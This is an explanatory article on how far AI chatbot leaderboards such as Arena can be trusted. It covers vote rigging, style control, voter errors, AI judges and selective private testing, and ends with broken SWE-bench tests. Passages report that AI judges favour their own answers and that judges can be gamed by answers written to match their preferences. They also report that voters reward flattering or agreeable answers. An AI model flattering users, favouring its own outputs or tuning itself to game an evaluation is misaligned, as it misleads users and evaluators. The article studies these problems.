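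Someone who stands to gain from the ranking could also try to add false votes. Arena hides the models' names partly to prevent this, but the protection fails if a voter can recognise a model from its writing. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Google, UC Berkeley and other institutions, found that software could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulation based on past votes, about a thousand false votes could change the order of the leading models if the site had no defences. In another simulation, which used about 1.7 million past votes, Min, Pang and colleagues raised models' ranks with only hundreds of false votes (*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, 2025).

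Neither team planted votes on the live site, and both warned Arena in 2024, months before they published. Arena already blocked bots, limited how often people could vote and looked for suspicious users. It worked with the first team on more protections, including logins and extra checks that voters are human. In 2025, Arena strengthened or added filters for prompts that expose a model's identity and for unusual voting patterns, which should make manipulation even harder.

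Arena stated in the first study that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. A careful attempt might still have escaped notice. The study concluded that the defences make manipulation much more expensive but cannot rule it out, because a wealthy attacker could pay many real people to vote.

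## How much do style and presentation raise an arena rating?

Arena's ratings can mislead even if nobody plants votes, because honest users may pick an answer for its length or layout. In 2024, LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, estimated that when two answers are otherwise evenly matched and differ in length by a typical amount, the longer one wins about 56% of the time. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, slightly more than the 39 points between first and 22nd place on the text board in November 2026. Lists, headers and bold text added only a few points each.

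### Length and formatting in the formula

Arena tries to remove these effects with a method called style control. It adds the differences between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, then estimates the effect of style and the strength of each model at the same time. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post that introduced the method, uses four features: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the software divides the difference between the two answers by their total:

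difference = (A − B) / (A + B)

Twenty extra tokens therefore count for little when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens (0.02) and for much more when they have 40 and 20 (0.33). The software then rescales the differences so that the four features are comparable. After this kind of rescaling, one unit is normally one standard deviation, which is roughly a typical difference. The full formula is:

ln(P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

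The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a user prefers A's answer. β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and one unit of strength equals about 174 Arena points. Each z is the rescaled difference in one feature, and each γ is a style coefficient that measures how much that difference helps. If the two answers have the same length and formatting, every z is zero and only the models' strengths matter. The adjusted ratings are meant to predict votes in this case.

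The software can separate style from strength because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. If model A beats model B more often when A's answers are unusually long, the software attributes part of A's success to length.

The table shows the coefficients from 2024. The last two columns convert them into Arena points and the chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

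| Feature | Coefficient | Points for one unit | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 50.5% |

Suppose model A has an ordinary rating of 1,300 and model B has 1,270, and A's answers are usually one unit longer but similarly formatted. A's 30-point lead means users prefer it in about 54% of votes. Length accounts for about 43 points, so style control would put A about 13 points behind B. The formula would then predict that A wins 48% of votes between answers of equal length. The real calculation adjusts every model at once, so the result would differ a little.

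The separate coefficients are less reliable than their sum, because the features tend to occur together. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers often contain lists, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the effect of length.

### The models that rose and fell

Style control changed the 2024 ranking most for small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers. The table shows each model's rank before and after LMSYS adjusted for all four features. Models could share a rank.

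| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1st → 1st | 1st → 1st |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th → 4th | 2nd → 1st |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th → 6th | 4th → 3rd |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6th → 11th | 4th → 11th |
| Grok-2-mini | 6th → 18th | 5th → 13th |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th → 10th | 14th → 7th |

These changes matched a common complaint at the time that GPT-4o-mini ranked too high and the Claude models too low. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, rose substantially, but its figures show a rise of one place on hard prompts and none overall. Among other open-weight models in the overall table, Mistral Large rose three places and Athene-70B fell one. The adjustment did not show that style had lifted open-weight models as a group, though three models are very few to judge by.

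In April 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and added the results to the formula. In the adjusted ranking, Grok-3 fell, as did an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to suit human preferences, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more plainly, rose.

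Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them for fun.

Users of a second voting site showed similar preferences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena that interrupts ordinary chats and asks users to compare two answers. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These are raw results, so they partly reflect that some of the models that write long answers are also better. Lack of education is unlikely to explain the results, since almost nine in ten users had attended or were attending college.

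When Scale AI adjusted for length alone, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to 10th. When it adjusted for formatting alone, OpenAI's o3, which often sent plain text, rose from ninth to fifth. The only open-weight model, the standard Llama 4 Maverick, moved from 13th to 12th after all the adjustments.

Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because people assume that a slow model has thought harder. Slow models may instead have given better answers in ways the formula didn't measure, in which case users were responding to the quality of the answers rather than the wait.

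Arena's text board now appears to use style control by default. In August 2025, Arena stopped using style control on its board for web-search answers because style affected votes differently there, which implies that it had become the default. If so, text-board ratings already exclude the part of the style advantage that Arena can measure, and subtracting another 43 points from a model because its answers look long would correct for that part twice.

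### Useful length and unmeasured style

Style control can remove some of the credit a model earns for better content. Suppose a user asks about a pain in the side, and one model adds a paragraph on the symptoms that need urgent care. The paragraph makes the answer longer and better, but the formula may attribute some of its appeal to style. LMSYS raised the same problem with step-by-step explanations, which could make an answer both longer and more accurate.

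The method can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for the features someone has chosen to count. Counting lists, headers and bold text does not detect a confident tone, flattery or agreement with a user's mistaken opinion. It also misses the effect of citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, 2026) found that users judging answers that draw on web searches were influenced by the number of citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims.

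A developer who wants a higher rating has a reason to train for whatever the formula leaves out. For example, a warmer tone might still raise a model's rating after long lists no longer do. Arena can start to measure tone, as it did in 2025, but only after someone notices the problem.

The evidence on flattery is mixed. Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 Arena votes from a dataset that LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* dates to April to July 2025. Liu's software scored answers on 11 surface features, including word count, bold text, hedging and flattery. The flattery score did not predict which answer won. However, such a score detects flattering language, so it can miss an answer that supports a user's opinion without complimenting them.

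Liu mainly wanted to know whether style still matters when two models are equally good. Across all the votes, the 11 features predicted the winner with a score of 0.656, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among models with similar win rates, the score fell to 0.585. Knowing which models were competing helped even less in those contests, with a score of 0.53. Liu called the top of the ranking "a beauty pageant" and concluded that formatting decides contests between evenly matched models.

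This conclusion is too strong. A score of 0.585 indicates weak prediction, and the models' identities could predict little because Liu had selected pairs with almost equal win rates. Two equally good models can also give answers of different quality to the same prompt. The better answer might have more paragraphs because it covers more of the question, so some of the remaining effect could be due to quality. Word count, the feature most likely to reflect a stronger model, lost 76% of its weight in the close contests.

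A randomised experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could prepare plain and decorated versions of an answer, with the same content, and show each to randomly chosen voters. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials, because the answers in its own vote data differed in many ways at once.

### Mistakes that voters overlook

A preference for tidy answers would matter less if voters reliably rejected wrong ones. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined about 5,200 early Arena votes to see how much errors affected people's choices. It compared the answers on 29 properties, including length, friendliness and errors. Length was a word count, and GPT-4-Turbo assessed the other properties. A regression estimated how often people would choose an answer that was better on one property and equal on the rest.

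Voters chose the answer with fewer severe errors 63% of the time. The rate was 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones, so voters were almost indifferent to both. GPT-4-Turbo, judging the same answers, chose the one with fewer severe errors 76% of the time.

Part of that difference comes from the study's design. GPT-4-Turbo had identified the errors itself, so it was likely to detect the same ones when it judged. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the errors it found. Any errors it labeled incorrectly would also make human voters look less sensitive to errors than they were.

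Li and colleagues found that people disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits. This was clearest for unsafe requests and casual conversation, which suggests that many of the disliked answers were refusals. A user who asks for a joke and is told what language models cannot do has good reason to prefer the other answer. The finding is more worrying for factual questions, where "I don't know" may be the only honest reply. People also preferred answers that supported opinions they had expressed and gave little weight to whether an answer corrected their mistakes.

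In a harsher critique, Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer said that a nine-inch round cake pan is the same size as a nine-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has almost twice the area, which the losing answer got right. In another, the winning answer gave the wrong scene for a line from *The Wizard of Oz*.

Surge sells human evaluation, so it benefits if customers distrust free public votes. It doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties and matters of taste. Surge would have disagreed with about half the votes if users had picked at random, so its 52% disagreement rate would mean that votes contain almost no information, which is hard to believe of Arena as a whole. In Liu's data, a model's overall win rate predicted the winner fairly well when a strong model met a weak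 one, with a score of about 0.73. Surge's examples show that voters sometimes reward plain mistakes, but 52% is a poor estimate of how often they do.

Voters may also struggle to choose when both answers are too good for them to judge. The software engineer Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, describes asking Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India. Both models gave long, detailed answers that mostly agreed but emphasised different points, and Goedecke could not tell which was better. Style is an easy way to decide in such cases. Goedecke also points out that people who are only comparing two answers may never test whether either works, as they soon would if they were trying to fix a program.

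In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional version of its text and search rankings that combines votes with factual accuracy. Software extracts the claims in each answer that can be checked online, and AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average estimate wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap gives a larger margin. The ranking formula weights these results at 25% and users' votes at 75%.

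Arena applied this to about 130,000 contests on the text board. Roughly 87% of the claims in those contests were true, and accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with users' preferences. A model can score well on accuracy by saying very little, since the system never penalises answers that make no claims. Keeping the votes in the formula limits this problem, because users tend to reject unhelpful answers.

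Most of the top models lost points as accuracy received more weight. This is partly to be expected when two measures are only weakly related, because models that are exceptional on one are usually closer to average on the other. But Arena found that most open-weight models also lost points, except Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3. Few open-weight models were at the top to begin with, so this effect may not fully explain their losses. Votes alone seem to make many open-weight models look somewhat better than a ranking that also counts accuracy does.

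The closed models also varied. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. A buyer who cares about factual accuracy would learn more from a model's accuracy results than from whether its weights are public.

The fact-checking also has limits, because AI agents can misjudge claims and the average gives important and trivial claims equal weight. A medical answer with nine correct background facts and one dangerous dose would still score 90% for accuracy.

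In the same post, Arena defends votes for style, saying that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" because a chat model needs to communicate well. This is fair for many uses. A clear layout makes a recipe easier to follow, and a person who wants a warm letter to a friend is right to choose the warmer draft. Arena's greater concern is that an attractive answer may hide a definite error, so it now measures errors directly as well as adjusting for style.

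### AI judges in place of voters

Many evaluations replace voters with a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. An AI judge is cheap and doesn't tire, and results from Li and colleagues suggest that a strong one may detect more mistakes than ordinary users do. But presentation also affects AI judges' choices, and the evidence for this includes experiments in which researchers deliberately changed the presentation.

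In a study from Microsoft and Yonsei University, reported in EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of cases when the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. The average across five kinds of presentation change was 28.6%. Rewriting can slightly alter an answer's meaning, so some reversals may be justified, but a judge that assessed only content should not reverse its choice this often.

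In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five AI judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Their bias towards a particular style, usually formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, where zero means no bias. Bias from answer order never exceeded 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, and length had little effect on GPT-4o. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change a ranking even if the answers stayed the same.

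AI judges also tend to favour their own writing, a problem that human voters don't have. On 30 September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than human voters choose those answers. For example, if human voters chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the same model acting as judge would choose them 68% of the time.

A judge that disagrees with voters isn't necessarily wrong, since it may have noticed errors they missed. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from human experts to separate quality from favouritism, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too highly, along with answers from other models in their families. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers, and found that much of the judges' preference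 for their own answers was deserved because those answers were right. But judges still showed a harmful preference for their own answers on tasks they had got wrong, which is also where a user most needs an independent opinion.

Favouritism towards related models could distort comparisons between open-weight and closed models when the judge comes from a competing family. If an evaluation's only judge is a GPT model, other GPT models could gain an unearned advantage over Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Using several judges from different companies, and excluding each judge's votes on its own family, would reduce the risk. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends auditing AI judges before relying on them and warns about the same biases towards length, order, formatting and related models.

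AI judges may also be easier to influence deliberately. Li and colleagues instructed four models to write answers with the three properties that a given judge most preferred, then measured how often each model's answer beat a reference answer from GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's own win rate rose from 50% to 82% when the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, but by less than one percentage point when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

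The researchers repeated the test on a small scale, with two of their own team judging answers to 80 prompts. The largest gain among the four models was 3.75 percentage points, or three prompts, and two models gained nothing. Writing answers to have the properties people liked least changed win rates much more, with one model's falling from about 24% to 4%. People who know they are taking part in a study probably read more carefully than casual visitors to Arena.

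According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, its provisional AutoEval scores come from reward models, automatic judges that learn from millions of users' votes to predict which answer people will prefer. AutoEval is therefore not an independent check on the voters. If voters reward length or a cheerful tone, a reward model will probably learn to do the same unless Arena corrects for it.

### Votes on a rendered web page

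On Arena's frontend board, where Kimi K3 took first place in July 2026, voters see a working page instead of the code. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* explains that traditional tests check whether code runs and passes a fixed set of cases, but people who build software care about more than that. For example, a person can see that a button is the same colour as the background, while a test script might only confirm that the button exists.

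A user who asks for a small hotel's booking page can judge its layout, colours, pictures and animation within seconds. They can also click through the form and notice if nothing happens. Other qualities are much harder to see:

- **Security:** an attacker might be able to read other guests' details through the form.
- **Maintainability:** the code might be so disorganised that the hotel's next developer has to start again.
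- **Failure cases:** two guests might be able to book the last room at the same moment.

Some of these problems can't arise on a page that has no real database or user accounts. In July 2026, Arena added a separate board for complete applications with databases, logins and connections to other services. Users there have more to test, but they have to think of the tests themselves, and few people will open a second browser window to check whether the hotel can sell the same room twice.

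Style control for text does little to correct for the appeal of a web page's colours or animation, because it counts features such as headers and bold passages. Arena could try to measure visual appeal and adjust for it, but that would be harder to justify than adjusting for style in chat. Someone who asks for a web page usually wants it to look good, so its appearance is part of the task.

A model's default design could still have an outsized influence on votes. Many people who ask for a hotel page won't specify fonts, spacing or colours, so the model has to choose them. The test instructions may also encourage it to put effort into the design. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* reproduces a prompt that asked every model to act as "a great UI/UX designer", and Willison recorded that an early version also told models to use a consistent colour palette. A model that had learned one very attractive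 layout could reuse it for hotels, bakeries and gyms, and win votes before anyone tried using the pages.

That advantage would be real for a bakery owner who accepts the first page the model produces. It would matter much less to a company with its own fonts, colours and templates, because any competent model could follow them. Arena's category for pages that follow a reference design is a better guide for such a company. In late November, that category had a different leader from the overall board. We might expect this if default design matters, but chance or differences in how well the models read images could also explain it.

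Some evidence suggests that users reward function as well as appearance. In November 2026, Arena described a method in which AI agents evaluate an application by operating it. A model trained with rewards from these interactions alone gained 50 Arena points, enough to win about 57% of votes against the version before this training. Training a model to build applications that work better should not have helped this much if voters cared only about looks. But the agents may have responded partly to appearance, so the gain doesn't measure the value of function alone.

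*Computer Agent Arena* found a similar result for a related task. It collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer for the user, and preference depended mainly on whether the agent did the job correctly. Users also liked agents that communicated well and corrected their own mistakes. But this result may not apply to faults that users cannot see, because it is usually easier to see whether an agent has changed the right setting than whether a booking form is secure.

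The link between length and votes is well established for text, though nobody can say exactly how much of it is due to style and how much to useful content. For web pages, an attractive default design may plausibly have lifted the ratings of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, but the ratings alone cannot confirm this. A direct test would keep the working code the same, change only the design, and show both versions to randomly chosen voters. A second test would keep the design the same and break something less obvious, such as a booking page's check that a room is still free. If the broken page won nearly half the votes, a high frontend rating would be little reason to trust a model with a real booking system.

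## Is the model that was ranked the model that was released?

The model that was ranked is not always the model that was released. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating that belonged to a different version of the model. The version people could download ranked much lower. Arena has since tightened its rules, but companies can still test many versions in private and release the one that voters like best.

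### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta reported a rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on Arena's text board, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison reported the second place in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and later added a correction because he had missed that Meta credited the rating to "an experimental chat version". Arena listed that version as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the name was accurate and Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But there was no notice that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

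Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that Meta called the experimental version "chat-optimised". The model had a showy style. In an example from Surge AI, a user asked what time it was, and the model replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that style control moved it from second place to fifth.

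When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked below several older closed models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Length and formatting therefore explain only part of the difference between the two versions. Meta's customisation must also have changed something that style control did not measure at the time, such as tone, or improved the answers in ways voters noticed.

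On 8 April, Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes and promised to add the downloadable version. In its statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Meta replied that it often experiments with different versions and looked forward to seeing what developers did with the open one.

People noticed the mismatch partly because they could try the released model themselves, and several testers got worse results than its Arena rating suggested. Outsiders would find it harder to detect the same substitution in a closed model, because they can't examine its weights.

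### Dozens of private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested many more versions on Arena than appeared in the public ranking. They combined Arena's published votes and ranking history with about 5,800 contests they had collected from the site themselves. The combined data covered about two million votes, 243 models and 42 developers.

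The researchers asked the codenamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. They found another 16 Meta variants on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43. The models' answers are sometimes wrong, so the counts are approximate. Meta also had an unusual number of versions to test in this period, just before it launched Llama 4.

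Several of the researchers, including the first author, worked for Cohere, which had entered its own open-weight models on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few contests.

Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large companies tested more because they made more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is weak evidence of equal access, because at least four of Cohere's tests were part of the researchers' own experiment.

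Arena also denied having an unstated policy, pointing to the rules for testing unreleased models that it had published in March 2024. But in the same reply, it promised that future rules would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear. It also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick.

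### The best of ten

Private testing can raise a model's published rating even if all its variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten variants, each with a true rating of 1,400, and Arena measures each one with a standard error of 8 points. About two-thirds of the measured ratings will fall within 8 points of 1,400, and the others will be further away. The highest of ten such measurements is, on average, 1.54 standard errors too high:

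1.54 × 8 ≈ 12 points

If the company picks that variant and Arena publishes its test score, a 1,400-point model will appear to have about 1,412 points. Testing more variants increases the error, but slowly.

| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5 points |
| 10 | 12 points |
| 27 | 16 points |
| 50 | 18 points |

A 12-point gain raises a model's expected share of votes against a previously equal opponent from 50% to only 51.7%. But scores on the text board were so close in November 2026 that 12 more points would have moved Kimi K3 from 22nd place to within one point of 10th.

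New votes don't have this error, because a variant that was lucky in the first test is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the next. If Arena rates the variant only on votes cast after it was chosen, its expected rating returns to 1,400. If Arena combines equal numbers of old and new votes, about half the error remains.

In practice, variants differ. Suppose their true ratings have an average of 1,400 and a standard deviation of 10 points, with the same measurement error as before. The best of ten will then score about 20 points above average:

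1.54 × √(10² + 8²) ≈ 20 points

About 12 of those points reflect voters' real preference for this variant over the other variants, and the remaining eight are luck. With enough new votes, the rating should settle near 1,412 instead of 1,400.

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagreed about the size of the effect partly because they counted different things. The study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would vary. Arena simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of about 11 points. This agrees with the calculation above if the standard error is about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes.

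Arena's figure accounts only for luck. In its reply, Arena argued that real differences between variants are not a bias, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. It later wrote that using pre-release tests to fit models to people's preferences was "a positive thing". This is reasonable if the aim is to please people like Arena's voters, but choosing among variants can improve a model's appeal without improving anything else.

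Arena's first reply emphasised that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison objected that this did not address the main problem, which is that a company could submit dozens of variants and keep all but the best score private. The unpublished scores would also be useful to readers, because a rating of 1,417 is less impressive if 26 similar models from the same company scored 1,380.

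The researchers also tested the effect on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, and a 17-point difference is well within the margin of error. The study's argument still holds, because a company that picks the higher of two scores benefits from such chance differences. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so part of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

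### Unequal votes and data

Each contest gives a developer information about what users ask and which answers they like. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. All closed models together received 61.4%, 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Arena objected that the study's figure for open models' share of the data, 8.8%, left out open-weight models such as Llama. Arena's own figure was 40.9%. The study's separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on how much data open models received.

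They disagree more about whether the distribution was fair. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of contests. The highest figure was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. Arena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Under rules LMArena (2025) published on 27 May that year, the site gave top-ten models three times the normal weight when choosing which models to show. The rule does not distinguish between open and closed models, but it favours closed ones whenever they hold most of the top places.

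A developer's access to Arena data also depended on who hosted its model. A developer that hosted its own model saw every prompt sent to it. If another company hosted the model, the developer could request only 20% of the data from the model's contests. Small open-weight developers often rely on other hosts, so this rule could easily put them at a disadvantage.

Providers got still more data by testing private variants. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Recent prompts were useful partly because users repeated themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

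Arena also dropped a larger share of open models than of closed ones. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from contests, though Arena's public list named only 47 as retired. The removals affected 87.8% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of closed models. Arena's reasons for retiring old models, including cost and the arrival of better ones, may account for some of the difference. But the researchers found that some of the dropped models did not meet Arena's criteria for removal.

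A model removed from Arena keeps a rating based on the prompts users sent before its removal. That rating can become outdated as prompts change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. An open-weight model that was unusually good at Russian would have gained from this change only if Arena was still showing it.

Removing a model can also affect the ratings of other models. The researchers simulated four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of contests on one type but 20% on the other. When the tasks changed after D had left, the Bradley–Terry formula ranked D too low and B too high, and misplaced the other two models. The researchers chose these win rates, so the simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking but not how much they distorted Arena's.

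These practices affected open-weight developers differently. Meta, which published Maverick's weights, had more private variants than any other company, and this gave it extra data and a wide choice of versions to release. Smaller open-weight developers and academic groups, which ran few or no private tests, lost most from the unequal exposure, the hosting rule and the removals.

### Training on arena data

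To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues gave three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model the same amount of training. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest were other instructions, mathematics and code.

They then tested the models on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They also tested the models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

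| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The study's most quoted figure, a gain of 112%, is the relative increase from the lowest win rate, 23.5%, to the highest, 49.9%, a difference of 26.4 percentage points. It does not mean that the model became twice as capable or that its Arena rating doubled. Even with the most Arena data, the model only matched Llama 3.1 8B.

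Arena objected that the experiment did not measure a gain in Arena itself, because Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge. The researchers had chosen Arena-Hard because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing different models, so it does not guarantee that training on Arena data would improve a model's results with human voters as much as it did with the AI judge, GPT-4o.

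The researchers concluded from the flat MMLU scores that the gains did not carry over to tasks outside Arena, but MMLU is too narrow to establish this. A model could learn to explain things more clearly, which would help people who chat with it, without answering more exam questions correctly. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data can greatly improve results on Arena-style prompts, as scored by an AI judge, but it doesn't show that any company used the data this way.

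### Arena's rules since the dispute

Before the dispute, a new model could enter the ranking once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Its first public rating could therefore be based on the same votes that had led its developer to choose it. In May 2025, LMArena began labeling a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models at the same time. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes.

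In September 2025, Arena dropped the ten-model threshold. If it first tested a model anonymously, it now marks the model's score "preliminary" until the model gets enough votes after its release. Arena does not state in its rules whether it discards the earlier votes. That determines how quickly the effect of a lucky test disappears.

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a company have a model ranked up to two weeks before its public release. The company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ.

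These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick out of the ranking unless Meta had made that version public in some other way. Arena also accepts models available only through a public service, and its latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives the Meta AI assistant as an example. A company could therefore get a high rating for a chat version on its own service while releasing different weights under a similar name. Anyone choosing a model to download needs to check that the exact name on Arena matches the name of the weights.

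Kimi K3 qualified through Moonshot's own service, before its weights were public. The written confirmation applies only to models that are not yet public by any route, so Arena's rules did not require Moonshot to show that the released weights were those of the ranked model. This is no reason to think they differed, and outsiders can now compare answers from the downloaded model with answers from Moonshot's service.

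The April 2026 policy also let developers choose a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Someone who downloads the same weights but leaves out those instructions may get different answers. The latest policy no longer includes this permission but doesn't explicitly forbid the practice.

Singh and colleagues had asked for larger changes. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, as they recommended, and says that public models normally have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments. But it has not adopted three of their other proposals:

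- publishing the score of every private variant
- setting a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time
- retiring equal shares of closed, open-weight and fully open-source models

Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and Arena still shares conversations with them to help improve it. At least a fifth of contests must be between two public models, so unreleased models may appear in up to four-fifths.

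### The companies that pay Arena

Arena sells evaluations through a service called AI Evaluations, which began in September 2025. It gives model developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of performance, based on data from Arena's users, and customers pay by usage. According to The Next Web (2026), the service was earning at a rate of $30 million a year by December 2025 and more than three times that by June 2026.

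Roof and Drew named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among Arena's customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. In October 2026, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena wrote in its funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it was beginning to fill that role (quoted in IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

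A customer cannot simply buy votes from Arena, because voting is anonymous. But Arena decides how often each model appears, how many private variants to test and when to retire a model. A company that depends on its largest customers has a reason to favor them in these decisions. Singh and colleagues' data ends before the paid service began, so it cannot show whether this has happened. Outsiders still cannot see how many variants each customer tested or how the unreleased ones scored.

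## Do software-engineering benchmarks mark answers correctly?

Software-engineering benchmarks mark many answers wrongly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, were broken. A verifier can accept a wrong solution (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false fail). If these mistakes happen at the same rates for every model, scores move closer together but the order stays the same. The order can change if the rates differ between models.

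### Tests written for one fix

SWE-bench and its successors grade models with tests that developers wrote to check their own fix, so the tests may depend on details that another good fix wouldn't share.

One example comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user complained that Pylint's diagrams of programs ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds, and wanted the diagram to show "a : String". The developers' fix included a new function called get_annotation, which their test file imports by name but the bug report never mentions. If a model makes the diagrams show type hints without creating a function of that name, the test file crashes before checking anything, and the solution fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls such tests "narrow".

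Tests can also cover more than the task describes. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developers had fixed three problems in one function in a single change. The task description covers only one problem, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed because of the other two.

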